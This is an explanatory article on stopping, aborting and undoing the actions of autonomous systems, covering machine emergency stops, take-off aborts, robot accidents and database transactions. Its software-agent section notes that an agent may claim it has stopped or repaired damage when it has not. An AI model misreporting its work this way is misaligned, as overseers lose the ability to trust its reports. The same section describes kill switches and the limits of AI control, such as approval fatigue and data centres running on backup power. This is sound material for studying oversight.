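# Stopping, aborting and undoing the actions of autonomous systems

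## What stopping, aborting and undoing involve

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Examples include factory robots, guided missiles, trading programs, driverless cars, and AI programs that write code, send emails and edit databases for their users. When one of these systems does the wrong thing, somebody has to interrupt the action and, where possible, repair its effects. The equipment for this varies widely between fields, but the same few concepts describe how it works and how it fails.

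### Ending an action and reversing it

Pausing an action means holding it so that it can continue later from the same place, as a viewer does with a film. In factories, Automation World, a trade publication, describes a "held" state in which a bottle filler or capper is ready to run but something prevents it. Stopping ends the action in an orderly way, as when a bus driver pulls in at the next stop and opens the doors. Aborting breaks the action off wherever it is, as when the driver slams on the brakes because a child has run into the road.

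Standards for machinery keep stopping and aborting apart. In one section of a specification for packaging machines, the OPC Foundation's *6.3.7 PackMLMachineStateMachineType*, the stopping routine brings the machine to a "controlled stop" and leaves it stationary with the power on. Under another section of the same specification, *6.3.6 PackMLBaseStateMachineType*, a machine can start aborting at any time, on a command or after a fault, and the aim is a "rapid safe stop". Clearing the faults afterwards takes a separate command. (Other standards sort stops into categories by when the power goes off.)

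Disengaging ends automatic control and passes control to a person or a fallback system while the activity continues. For example, a driver who taps the brake with cruise control on disengages it. The car keeps moving, and the driver now controls its speed.

Unlike these, rolling back repairs damage by returning a system to an earlier recorded state, called a checkpoint, as when a writer reopens yesterday's copy of a document. It discards all changes made since the checkpoint, both good and bad. Cloudflare, which hosts software for other companies, warns in its documentation that recovering an agent's files from a snapshot can lose edits made after the snapshot.

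Compensating leaves the earlier action on the record and adds a new one to offset it. For example, a shop that refunds a purchase keeps the record of the sale and adds a refund. Database engineers turned compensation into a formal method for long transactions, but there, as in shops, it can leave the action's consequences in place. A customer who missed a flight because of a faulty alarm clock is refunded only the price of the clock.

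### The five steps of a stop

Pressing a stop button is one step in a longer sequence. Someone or something has to notice the fault and decide that it justifies a stop. The command then has to reach the system, and the system has to act on it. Last, the effects under way have to settle, as when a heavy wheel spins down or emails already in the outbox go out.

Stop latency is the time from the start of the fault to the end of its last harmful effect, so it is the sum of all five:

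stop latency = noticing + deciding + delivery + acting + settling

Suppose a company asks an AI program to remove duplicate customer records, and it starts deleting good ones at 10 a second. An employee notices after 30 seconds and takes another 20 to decide that this is a fault. The stop command takes 5 seconds to arrive. The program halts immediately, but deletions already in the queue run for 10 more seconds. Over the full 65 seconds, the company loses 650 good records.

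Suppose the company now buys a channel that delivers the command instantly. This saves 5 seconds, or 50 records, which is the most any improvement to the channel can save, and 600 records are still lost. An alarm that detected the fault in 5 seconds instead of 30 would save 250. A rule that let a program decide immediately would save 200, and a way to empty the queue would save 100. These figures assume a steady rate of damage. If the program were speeding up, each second cut from the total would save more records, because the seconds removed are the last ones, when the damage is fastest.

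### Safe states and points of no return

Stopping a system safely means bringing it to a safe state, a condition in which it can be left without causing further harm. For many machines, though not all, this is standing still with the power off. A lift halted between floors traps the people inside, and an airliner at cruising height must reach a runway before it is in a safe state.

Whether a system can reach a safe state can also change from one second to the next. The point of no return is the moment after which aborting an action is impossible or more dangerous than finishing it. For aircraft take-offs, this point is unusually exact. The crew has a speed for each take-off, called V1. The *Pilot Guide to Takeoff Safety* from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, defines V1 as both the highest speed at which the crew can begin to reject the take-off and still stop on the runway, and the lowest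 speed at which the aircraft can lose an engine, keep going and clear the end of the runway by 35 feet. Above V1, the advice is to continue the take-off unless the pilot has reason to think the aircraft is unsafe or unable to fly.

Pilots often call V1 the "decision speed", and the guide objects to the name. A pilot who starts deciding at V1 is too late, since the aircraft will be going faster by the time they brake. The legal definition in the Code of Federal Regulations' *14 CFR § 25.107* (2013) accounts for this delay by requiring V1 to be at least the speed at which the engine fails plus the speed the aircraft gains before the pilot's first stopping action. A writer for the Flight Safety Foundation petitioned the regulator to rename V1 "takeoff action speed", but the petition had received no comments two years later.

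Near V1 a heavy jet covers 200 to 300 feet every second, so by the FAA's figures a delay of a second or two uses up several hundred feet of runway. Test pilots, who know that a rejected take-off is coming, switch the aircraft from accelerating to braking in about a second or less. The certified stopping distance is typically 400 to 600 feet longer to allow for the slower reactions of line pilots, who have no such warning, but this allowance does not include time to decide whether to stop.

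In one accident in the guide, two tires failed and the crew felt a vibration at 120 knots. The captain began to stop four to eight seconds later, just after V1. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway at 35 knots and came to rest with its nose in a swamp. The guide lists 97 overruns after rejected take-offs between 1959 and 2003, and in 55% of them the crew began to stop above V1.

An abort can do harm even when nothing is physically moving, because it can leave a partial action, which is a multi-step action stopped after some steps have taken effect but before the rest have. The standard example is a bank transfer that halts after the money has left one account but before it reaches the other, which is worse than either a completed transfer or no transfer. Near a point of no return, the choice is therefore often between finishing the action and leaving it partly done, with harmful results.

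An action is irreversible if no later step can restore the earlier state or acceptably repair it. Some actions are irreversible by nature, like sending a confidential file to a stranger. Whether others can be reversed depends on what people did beforehand. The 650 deleted records are permanently lost if no copy exists. If the company saved a checkpoint at midnight, it can restore them all, but it will lose every legitimate change made since then.

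### Failing to trip and tripping needlessly

Engineers say that a protective device "trips" when it shuts something down. It can go wrong by failing to trip when there is danger or by tripping when there is none.

Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, illustrates the conflict with a pipeline that has two safety valves, one behind the other. Either valve can shut off the flow alone, so the pair fails in an emergency only if both stick open. But either valve can also close by accident, so adding the second valve doubles the number of needless closures. By contrast, according to Control Engineering's *Hardware configuration of redundant safety integrated systems*, requiring two contacts to agree before a plant shuts down reduces nuisance trips caused by one faulty contact but doubles the risk of failing to shut down in a real emergency.

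To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose that a detector misses one real danger in 100 and gives a false alarm once in ten years. Suppose also that repairs take about a day, and that a tenth of all failures have a shared cause and affect every detector at once.

| Arrangement | Real dangers missed | Needless trips |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1 in 100 | one in 10 years |
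| Two, either can trip | about 1 in 900 | one in 5 years |
| Two, both must agree | about 1 in 50 | one in 100 years |
| Three, any two must agree | about 1 in 800 | one in 100 years |

Voting among three detectors misses fewer dangers and raises fewer false alarms than a single detector, which is why plants pay for it. With three detectors, shared causes account for about four fifths of the missed dangers, and a fourth detector of the same make would barely help. For any given set of detectors, though, adjusting the threshold still trades missed dangers against false alarms. An alarm set to go off at a lower pressure catches more real surges but also responds to more harmless ones.

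Needless trips lose production, and Ye gives two other reasons to limit them. Operators bypass a device they no longer trust, sometimes permanently, and every restart is another chance for human error. The engineering standard that Ye quotes nonetheless classes a fault that causes a needless trip as a "safe failure", because it puts the equipment into a safe state. That is reasonable for a pipeline but plainly false for a jet near V1. The FAA guide estimates that in about 52% of the 97 overruns the aircraft could have continued the take-off and landed normally. In one overrun, a cockpit side window came open four knots above V1. The crew rejected the take-off, and the aircraft hit a blast fence and caught fire.

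### Software agents and the places to stop them

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, takes in text and produces text. A software agent is such a model run in a loop, in which it chooses actions, receives the results and chooses again. The model "never runs anything on its own", according to *How tool use works*, documentation from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. An ordinary program called the harness passes messages to the model and carries out the actions it requests. Each requested action, such as deleting a file or sending an email, is called a tool call.

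*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request, along with instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the model returns a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the conversation and sends the updated conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, and one request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

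This design allows the system to be stopped between tool calls, when ordinary code is in control. But a pause between calls can't stop a command that is already running, and a single command can delete an entire folder. Web searches and some code execution also run on Anthropic's servers, which may complete several such operations before the customer's harness receives anything.

A stop can act at several places, and the closest to the model is its instructions. A user can type "stop", or write in advance that the agent must ask before deleting anything. This requires nothing extra and allows an orderly finish. But it works only if the model complies, and the model cannot respond to a message until the harness delivers it. An agent's claim that it has stopped or repaired the damage is also not good evidence that it has. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the general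 point with a booking agent, which might say "Your flight has been booked", although success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

The harness can end the loop, or withhold a tool call until a person approves it. In principle, approval is the ideal stop because it comes before any damage, but in practice people stop checking what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so most prompts interrupted users needlessly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", and also a setting that turns all the prompts off. Ye's plant operators similarly bypass a shutdown system that trips too often.

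The operating system is outside the harness. It runs every program on the computer as a process and can kill any of them, even if the model and the harness don't respond. But killing a process is an abort in the strict sense. It can leave a file half written, and jobs the agent has started on other machines keep running.

Access credentials are the passwords and keys that let an agent into services such as a database or an email account. Their owner can stop the agent from using those services by revoking the credentials, though the agent itself may keep running. This works even against copies of the agent that nobody has located, but it protects only the services that check the revoked credentials.

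The last resort is to cut the power. This is the popular idea of a kill switch, a control that halts a whole system at once and does not depend on that system's cooperation. Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, point out that cutting power to one chip is very different from cutting power to a data center, and that broader interventions can do more collateral damage. There is also not always a single power supply to cut, because the most capable systems run across many computers, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes. Data centers also have their own generators and batteries in case the grid fails. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, cite two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and on-site backup power kept them running.

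## Emergency stops on machines and industrial robots, from the 1960s

In 1961 a car plant installed a robot to take parts out of a die-casting machine, and during the 1970s robots became common in the car industry. Cutting the power works well for stopping a fan or a small conveyor belt, but it can create new dangers on a robot. The motors help hold the arm up, so without power it can sag before its brakes grip. A gripper that needs power to stay closed drops its load. A grinding wheel keeps spinning, and does so for longer if the machine normally uses the motor as a brake.

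A robot that has stopped moving can also keep injuring someone. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, investigated a death at a die-casting plant in July 1984. A worker had entered the area around a running robot, perhaps to clear scrap metal off the floor with an air hose. The back of the robot swung round and pinned him against a steel pole, which the company had installed to limit the arm's movement if it went out of control. The robot stalled, but its program kept driving it toward the next position, so it kept pressing on his chest. A colleague found him after hearing the air hose hiss for 10 to 15 minutes. Co-workers tried several times to move the robot with its hand-held controller, and freed him only after someone fetched the controller from another robot. He died five days later.

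The robot was already stationary, and the rescuers needed it to move. Sanderson and colleagues suggested software that would reverse a robot's motion when the robot met an obstruction. One US manufacturer had already built such a system.

### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power.

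In a category 0 stop, the power goes off at once, and brakes or friction bring the machine to rest. The *Glossary* from Universal Robots, a Danish maker of robot arms, calls this an uncontrolled stop. Each joint brakes as fast as possible, so the arm can leave its programmed path and might hit something beside it. Category 0 suits a light conveyor that halts almost immediately, and a robot with a faulty control system, because a gentler stop would depend on that system.

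In a category 1 stop, the controller uses the motors to slow the machine and cuts the power once it has stopped. A robot arm stays on its programmed path while it slows. This suits a heavy saw blade, which a motor can brake much faster than friction can.

A category 2 stop slows the machine in the same way but leaves the power on, and the control system checks that the machine stays where it stopped. This suits a robot that holds a car door while a worker fits a part to the door, because the robot keeps its grip and can resume from the same position. But the worker is standing beside a machine that could move, and relies on the control system to detect any movement.

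The international standard for emergency stops, ISO 13850 (*Safety of machinery*, 2015), requires them to be category 0 or 1. The designer chooses between the two after assessing the risks. The stop must not create additional hazards, so some equipment may have to keep running. One example in the standard is a magnetic chuck, which holds a piece of metal in place while the machine works on it. If an electromagnetic chuck lost power before the machine had stopped, the piece could fly off.

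### Emergency stops and protective stops

A person triggers an emergency stop, usually by pressing a red button, whereas a sensor triggers a protective stop. The sensor may be a laser scanner, a pressure-sensitive mat or a light curtain, which detects anything that breaks a row of light beams.

According to Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table*, an emergency stop on the company's current robots is category 1 and also removes power from the tool connection at the end of the arm. A protective stop, which the company calls a safeguard stop, is category 2 and leaves the tool connection unaffected. A gripper that needs power from that connection to hold its load would therefore drop it in an emergency stop but not in a protective stop. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* warns that the robot's safety system does not monitor the tool. Whoever fits the gripper must make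 sure it fails safely.

Manufacturers say that an emergency stop must not replace guards and sensors. Universal Robots explains that it "requires a manual action", and *Safety-rated Stop Function*, from the Korean robot maker Doosan Robotics, also describes it as a complementary measure. The stop latency of a button includes the time a person takes to notice the problem and decide to press it. In the 1984 accident, noticing alone took at least ten minutes, and the victim could not press a button himself. A light curtain across the gap in the railings could have stopped the robot before it touched him.

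To shorten the decision, ISO 13850 requires that a single action be enough to trigger the stop and that people be able to press the button without first considering the consequences, as a pilot near V1 must. The machine's designer has to consider them in advance and decide how much each button should stop. A button normally stops the whole machine, but it can stop less if halting all the linked machinery would be dangerous. The stop must also leave other protective functions working, such as fire suppression and the release of trapped people.

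The standard excludes hand-held machines and any machine on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. A hot metal plate, for example, stays hot long after its power goes off. If burns are the only danger, an emergency stop would give workers false confidence without protecting them.

### Restarting, and working beside a live robot

An emergency stop stays in force until someone deliberately resets it, typically by twisting or pulling the button back out. The reset must not start the machine. Starting it requires a separate command, because the person at the button may not know whether anyone is still inside.

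Two of the four deaths in Japan that Sanderson and colleagues reviewed followed a restart. One worker reactivated a robot before he was completely out of its way, and it crushed him against another machine. In the other case, a worker started a welding robot while a colleague was still within its reach.

Separate reset and start commands do not protect a person inside the guarded area if someone outside gives both without looking. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the standard on positioning safeguards, therefore requires further measures against an unexpected restart where a person can stand entirely inside the area. It also has rules to keep reset and start controls out of reach from inside. Restarting after a protective stop is less strictly controlled. According to Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ*, the robot can resume automatically or wait for a manual reset, depending on how the installer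 sets it up.

Programming a robot often means standing next to it while it moves, where a light curtain would stop the work. The programmer therefore holds a three-position enabling switch, which allows movement only while it is held lightly in the middle position. Releasing the switch or squeezing it hard stops the robot. A frightened person may let go or clench their hand, and a simple hold-to-run switch would keep the robot moving if they clenched. On Universal Robots' arms, both reactions trigger a category 2 stop, and the tool's speed in this mode is initially limited to 250 mm per second.

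### Stops that survive a fault

A stop has to work even when part of the machine is broken. One precaution is to wire the button so that a break in the circuit has the same effect as pressing it. If someone cuts a wire in the emergency-stop circuit of a Universal Robots arm, the robot makes a category 0 stop. The drawback is that a loose connector also stops production.

Another precaution is to build two independent channels that check each other, so that no single fault can disable the stop. This is called a Category 3 architecture, a term unrelated to the stop categories. A separate scale of performance levels, from a to e, rates how reliable a safety function is. Universal Robots rates its current safety functions at level d, the second highest, with a dangerous failure rate below 0.00000018 per hour, or about one failure in 630 years of continuous running. This figure covers only the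 robot, so the installer has to add the failure rates of the light curtain and any other components the stop depends on.

Doosan Robotics rates its emergency stop at level e and its protective stop at level d. By the company's figures, the protective stop's dangerous failure rate is about 14 times that of the emergency stop, although the protective stop is the one that protects workers who have not noticed any danger.

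A performance level does not show how quickly the robot stops. Universal Robots (2018) published both kinds of figure for its older UR3, UR5 and UR10 arms, all at level d:

| Safety function | What happens | Architecture | Longest stopping time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop, controlled | Motors slow the joints, then the power goes off | Category 2 | about 300 ms (UR3) or 400 ms (UR5, UR10) |
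| Emergency stop, timed | The power goes off after 524 ms in any case | Category 3 | 1,250 ms |
| Safeguard stop | Motors slow the joints, and the power stays on | Category 2 | about 300 ms (UR3) or 400 ms (UR5, UR10) |

Pressing the button starts both emergency functions. The controller begins to slow the joints, and timers start in two separate microprocessors. The arm normally stops within 400 ms. If the controlled stop fails, the timers cut the power at 524 ms, regardless of how the joints are moving. In the worst case, the arm is still moving at full speed at that point and takes about another 0.7 seconds to stop. The power cut is slower than the controlled stop but better protected against faults. The controlled stop has a Category 2 architecture, which relies on periodic checks, and a single fault can disable it between checks.

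Universal Robots filters certain diagnostic signals to avoid false alarms, so its robots can take up to 25 ms to detect some faults. The company advises designers to assume 33 ms.

### How far away a sensor must be

A light curtain protects people only if the machine stops before they reach it. SICK's *From theory to safe implementation* (2025), from a sensor manufacturer, traces the rule for this distance to a European standard of 1998. The current version is the third edition of ISO 13855, published in November 2024. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula:

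S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

S is the distance in millimeters between the sensor's detection zone and the danger. K is the speed at which a person approaches, and T is the time from when the sensor trips until the danger ends. DDS allows for how far a hand or body can get past the sensor before tripping it, and Z covers other allowances, such as measurement errors and worn brakes.

If a machine takes 0.5 seconds to stop, a person walking toward it at 1,600 mm per second, the standard's walking speed, covers 1,600 × 0.5 = 800 mm in that time. The light curtain must therefore be at least 800 mm from the danger, plus the other allowances.

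People reach faster than they walk, so K is 2,000 mm per second for a reaching arm. A machine that stops in 0.2 seconds would need a distance of 400 mm. If this speed gives a distance above 500 mm, the designer can recalculate with the walking speed, but the result must not fall below 500 mm. To find the stopping time, a designer can measure ten stops and use the slowest, or add up the response time of the safety equipment, the time the machine takes to stop and a tolerance.

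For the UR10, the formula gives a distance of 640 mm for the controlled stop of 400 ms and 2,000 mm for the worst case of 1,250 ms. The sensor's own delay and the other allowances add to both distances. Universal Robots leaves the choice to the installer but typically recommends the shorter time, because the protective stop is the one meant to protect people. An installer who follows this advice saves over a meter of floor but accepts the risk of a fault in the controlled stop.

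The 2024 edition added a calculation for machines that travel, because the machine may also approach the person. Suppose a driverless cart moves at 1,000 mm per second. Its safety system takes 0.1 seconds to respond, and the cart then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.4 seconds. It rolls 100 mm before braking and 200 mm while braking, so the required distance grows from 800 to 1,100 mm.

These distances may not protect people who run, jump or fall toward a machine, or children under 14, because ISO 13855 does not cover them. A person running at 4,000 mm per second would cross the 800 mm in 0.2 seconds and reach the machine while it was still moving. The distances also do not protect against parts that a machine throws out.

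On newer robots, such as current Universal Robots arms, the installer can set a maximum stopping time or distance, and the robot continuously limits its speed so that it can always stop within that limit. A heavy load or an outstretched arm then makes the robot move more slowly instead of making the stop longer.

### Deaths and injuries around stopped robots

US records suggest that many victims of fatal workplace accidents involving robots were repairing or unblocking one. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each description to confirm that a robot was involved. He found 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power struck or otherwise touched the victim. At least 24 happened during maintenance, and in 12 of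 those the victim was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or tracing a fault.

A robot that needs such work has often stopped already. From outside the fence, a robot waiting for a signal looks much like one that is switched off, and the repair itself can supply the signal. Layne describes one worker who was removing debris from a driverless forklift when it reactivated and crushed him. Another worker was standing on a robot, looking for tools, when the molding machine began its next cycle. In a third case, someone accidentally tripped a light sensor, and a robotic platform struck the victim.

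An emergency stop is not designed for this work. ISO 13850 does not count it as a measure against unexpected start-up, because anyone can reset it. The usual protection is lockout, in which the worker disconnects every source of energy and padlocks the switch. Layne recommends a complete power shutdown with lockout for non-routine work. Someone may still have to approach the machine before that shutdown. A study of injury claims in Ohio includes the case of a worker who reached under a driverless vehicle for a safety switch, and the wheel moved and ran over his hand.

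That study, *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), covers much milder injuries. Three reviewers read 2,399 possible claims and confirmed 1,076, of which 85% involved no more than a week off work. About half of the confirmed claims involved a powered robot and 18.8% an unpowered one, while the rest didn't include enough information to tell. Among claims with a known power status, more than a quarter therefore involved a robot with its power off, which is still heavy and awkward to work on. Across all the claims, a fifth of the injuries came from overexertion, such as from lifting robot parts, and a tenth from falls, slips and trips.

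US employers must report the more serious non-fatal injuries to OSHA, the workplace safety regulator. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 robot accidents in these reports for 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, and the injuries were mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso.

None of these counts gives the risk per robot or per hour of work. The number of deaths also depends on what the researcher counts as a robot, since the census has no separate code for robots. EHS Today reported an earlier government count of at least 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, about 50% more than Layne found over a longer period. In Ohio, yearly claims fell by 51% over the two decades, and Suresh and colleagues think new safety standards may have contributed. This is plausible because claims fell while robots were spreading quickly, but the study had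 no comparison group to separate the effect of the standards from that of other changes in factories. Deaths have continued, and OSHA's *Accident Search Results* lists one from February 2024, when a robot arm crushed a worker.

### The 2025 robot standard

ISO's *Robotics* (2025) targets several of these dangers. It is the new edition of ISO 10218-1, which sets safety requirements for robot manufacturers, and the first major revision since 2011. By Universal Robots' count, the old edition named four safety functions and the new one defines 15, with criteria that a laboratory can test. The 15 functions include limits on stopping time and stopping distance.

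The standard now explicitly requires a safety-rated interlock that prevents the robot from restarting until certain conditions are met. Only one source at a time may command the robot, so a program on the network cannot set it moving while a technician has control through the hand-held unit. Manufacturers must also supply a three-position enabling switch with every robot. Previously they could leave it out on robots that limit their own force to work safely beside people.

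The standard also requires manufacturers to assess cyber threats, because an intruder who changes a robot's speed limits can make its safety distances too short. It avoids the common term "collaborative robot" because only a whole application can be safe for people to work alongside. For example, an arm that can safely bump into someone is still dangerous if it is holding a knife.

The new edition applies to new products. Universal Robots plans to have its range certified by January 2027 and will offer the new software free to owners of compatible older robots. The software will give those robots some of the new safety functions, but they will remain certified only to the 2011 edition.

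## Undo in databases and long transactions, from the 1970s

An emergency stop doesn't undo a robot's work, so a half-welded part stays half welded. Software, by contrast, can undo a change to a record if it has kept the old value. During the 1970s, database engineers turned this into a general method, which suited banks and airlines especially well.

### All or nothing

Undo in databases starts from the atomic transaction, a group of steps that either all take effect or none do. A transaction that succeeds "commits", and its effects become permanent. If it fails, it "aborts", and the database undoes the transaction's changes. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, traced the idea to contract law, where a deal binds either all the parties or none.

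*The Recovery Manager of the System R Database Manager* (Gray, McJones and colleagues, 1981) describes how an experimental IBM database undid transactions. Its example is a bank transfer, which subtracts money from one account, adds it to another, writes a line in a history file and reports success. The programmer marks where the transfer begins and ends, and a single command undoes everything done since it began.

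Aborting was routine on such systems. In the experience of Gray and colleagues, about 97% of transactions succeeded, and almost all the others failed because a user had typed something wrong or canceled. At one transaction per second, that meant about two undos a minute, so undoing had to be about as fast as ordinary work.

### The write-ahead log

A crash is harder to handle than a cancellation, because it wipes the computer's memory and can leave only some of the changes on the disk. The database therefore keeps a log of the old and new value of everything it changes. Engineers call this a write-ahead log because each entry must reach the disk before the changed data does. The transaction commits when its final log entry, the commit record, reaches the disk.

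Suppose account A holds $500, account B holds $200, and a customer moves $100 from A to B. The log receives four entries:

1. Transfer begins
2. Account A: old value 500, new value 400
3. Account B: old value 200, new value 300
4. Transfer commits

After a crash, the database reads the log and either undoes or completes the transfer:

| Moment of the crash | Entries on disk | What the database does on restarting | A and B afterwards |
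|---|---|---|---|
| Between debit and credit | 1 and 2 | Finds no commit record and restores A's old value | $500 and $200 |
| After the credit, before the commit record | 1 to 3 | Restores both old values | $500 and $200 |
| After the commit record, before the new balances reach the disk | 1 to 4 | Writes both new values | $400 and $300 |

If A's new balance could reach the disk before its log entry, a crash between the two writes would leave $400 in the account and no record that it had held $500.

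The computer can also crash again during the repair, so the repair must be safe to repeat. Setting A to $500 twice is harmless, but adding $100 twice would leave A $100 too high. Gray solved this by giving the data version numbers, so that the database could detect and skip a change it had already made.

Recovery had a fairly low overhead. Gray and colleagues estimate that it added about 10% to the cost of building System R, and that keeping the log typically added less than 5% to the number of instructions the computer ran. Disk traffic rose more, by about 25% for the bank transfer. With a checkpoint every five minutes, the database took about 15 seconds on average to restart.

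### Two-phase commit

If A and B are at different banks, each bank has its own log, and one could commit while the other aborts. Two-phase commit prevents this by giving the decision to one computer, the coordinator. The protocol was still little known in 1978, when Gray's *Notes on data base operating systems* listed an earlier publication as its "first (only) public mention".

In the first phase, the coordinator asks each bank whether it is prepared to commit. Before answering yes, a bank saves on disk everything it would need to complete or undo its part. In the second phase, the coordinator tells the banks to commit if all of them said yes, and to abort otherwise. Gray compares this to a wedding, in which the minister asks both people and pronounces them married only after each has said "I do".

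A bank can abort on its own only until it says yes. Suppose bank B says yes and then loses contact with the coordinator. If the coordinator has decided to commit, bank A may already have subtracted the $100, and the money will vanish if B aborts. If the coordinator has decided to abort, B will create $100 by committing. B can't tell which decision was made, so it has to wait with the customer's account locked. A time limit doesn't help, because B still won't know the decision when the time runs out.

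B can try asking A. If A has received the decision, B can follow it, and if A has not yet voted, both can safely abort. But if A has also voted yes and received no decision, both banks must wait until the coordinator recovers. An administrator can force a decision, but may guess wrong.

Once a bank says yes, it can therefore neither back out nor go forward on its own. A stop command that reaches it in this state cannot safely take effect. The protocol can only keep this period short, which Gray gives as the protocol's purpose.

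### Work that lasts for hours

Undoing a transaction is safe only if nobody has used its results. Colombo and Pace's *Recovery within Long Running Transactions* (2011) gives the example of a transfer that brings €100 into an account while another moves €90 out of it. If the first transfer fails, the account may not hold enough for the second, which then fails too. Databases prevent this by locking each record that a transaction changes, so other transactions must wait until that one commits or aborts.

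This works when transactions are short. According to Gray, the largest airlines and banks of 1981 had about 100 transactions active at any instant, each lasting a second or two. But a customer planning a trip may take days to decide, and if the database locked the flight's record for that long, nobody else could book a seat.

Long transactions are also more likely to deadlock, which happens when two transactions each wait for a record the other has locked. The database then has to abort one of them. Gray reports that deadlocks appear to increase with the square of the number of transactions running at once and with the fourth power of their size. With 10,000 active transactions instead of 100, all of the same size, there would be 10,000 times as many deadlocks. Databases of the time also tended to abort all unfinished transactions when they restarted, which was tolerable if it lost a few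 seconds of work but not if it lost a week's.

A travel agent also has to deal with an airline and a hotel that keep their own databases. Each booking is a finished transaction for the company that takes it, so the agent can't abort it and can only make another transaction, such as a cancellation.

### Sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a chain of short ones. Each step commits immediately and releases its locks, and the programmer supplies a compensation for it. If T1, T2 and so on are the steps, and C1, C2 and so on are their compensations, a saga of n steps should end in one of two ways:

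T1, T2, …, Tn

T1, …, Tj, Cj, …, C1

In the second case, the saga fails after step j, and the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order.

The order of undoing matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. Colombo and Pace describe an online bookshop that reduces its stock count, packs the books, charges the customer and books a courier. If no courier is available, the shop must unpack the books before it raises the stock count again. Otherwise it could sell a book that is still sealed in a parcel.

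Compensation predates 1987. Colombo and Pace trace it to a 1973 proposal, and Gray had already suggested that each completed step should record in the log how to compensate for it. Garcia-Molina and Salem were mainly trying to stop long jobs from delaying short ones in a single database. Sagas later also became useful as companies split their software into services with separate databases. In A curious mind's blog post *Saga Transactions* (2019), an engineer recalls teams that used the pattern without knowing about the original paper.

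Suppose a program books a trip in three steps:

| Step | Result | Compensation | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight, $400 | Booked | Cancel for a $60 fee | $60 |
| Hotel, $300 | Booked | Cancel, but the hotel refuses a refund | $300 |
| Rental car | None available | None needed | $0 |

When the car booking fails, the program cancels the hotel and then the flight. The program has followed the saga correctly, but the customer has paid $360 and has no trip. A rollback would have cost nothing, but neither the airline nor the hotel offers one.

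The program could have avoided the loss by trying to book the car first. It generally makes sense to start with the steps most likely to fail and finish with those that are expensive to reverse. Colombo and Pace describe another approach, in which the program makes provisional bookings, stores a confirmation and a cancellation for each, and then runs either all the confirmations or all the cancellations. This works only with sellers that offer provisional bookings. With $360 at stake, the program could also sensibly try another rental company, or ask whether the customer still wants the trip without a car, before undoing anything.

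### What sagas give up

A saga is not atomic, because outsiders can see and act on its intermediate states. If the program books the last room in a hotel, another traveler may find the hotel full and book elsewhere. Canceling the booking later does not bring that traveler back. Stock exchanges have a similar problem when they cancel mistaken trades after a buyer has resold the shares.

Restoring an old value can also erase changes that others have made since. Suppose a hotel has 10 free rooms, the saga takes one, and another guest then takes one, which leaves 8. If the compensation restored the old value of 10, the count would omit the other guest's booking. It should add one room instead, which gives 9. Gray pointed out that this works for quantities that programs only add to and subtract from, but nobody knew how far it would generalize.

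A compensation can also fail. If the hotel's website is down when the program tries to cancel, the program can try again later. If the hotel rejects the cancellation, a person has to take over. Gray's last resort was a compensation that sends a person the message "Help, I can't handle this". Thirty years later, Colombo and Pace's bookshop still notifies a human operator when a compensation fails.

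A compensation is designed to reverse a completed step, and a step that stopped halfway may need a different repair. Each step must therefore be atomic, or the program must find out how far the step got before choosing what to do.

### Holding back messages

Restoring a database does not take back a message that someone has already read. A system that may roll back must therefore hold its messages to the outside world until it is certain that the work they report will not be undone. Engineers call this the output commit problem. System R did not hold its messages, which Gray and colleagues call a "major design error". A bank clerk could see "TRANSFER DONE" on the screen just before a crash undid the transfer.

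Gray sorted actions by whether the system could undo them, much as developers later did for software agents. "Unprotected" actions, such as writing to a temporary file, do not need undoing. The system must be able to undo "protected" actions, such as changing a bank balance. "Real" actions, such as operating a cash dispenser, are irreversible.

The system should postpone real actions, such as paying out cash from a machine, until the transaction commits. Until then, it only writes them in the log, so an abort can discard them before they have any effect. If the system crashes while carrying them out after the commit, it may not know whether the machine has already paid out the cash. Gray proposed numbering each action so that the system could discard duplicates.

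Holding messages back slows the system's responses, and it is impossible when the program needs a reply before it can continue. A travel program can't wait until the whole trip is settled before requesting a seat from the airline, because the trip depends on the airline's reply. It has to send the request early and rely on compensation if the trip falls through.

### Retrying after an unclear interruption

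Suppose the program asks the airline for a $400 seat, and the connection drops before a reply arrives. If the request never reached the airline, giving up leaves the customer without a flight, but if the airline made the booking and only the reply was lost, trying again buys a second seat. *Fault Tolerance and Data Consistency Using Distributed Sagas* describes the same problem in a trip-booking service, whose users might try again after an error and book everything twice.

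An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Buying a seat is not idempotent, but an idempotency key can make it so. The program creates a unique key for the purchase and sends it with the request. The airline stores the key with the result. If a request with the same key arrives again, the airline returns the stored result instead of making another booking.

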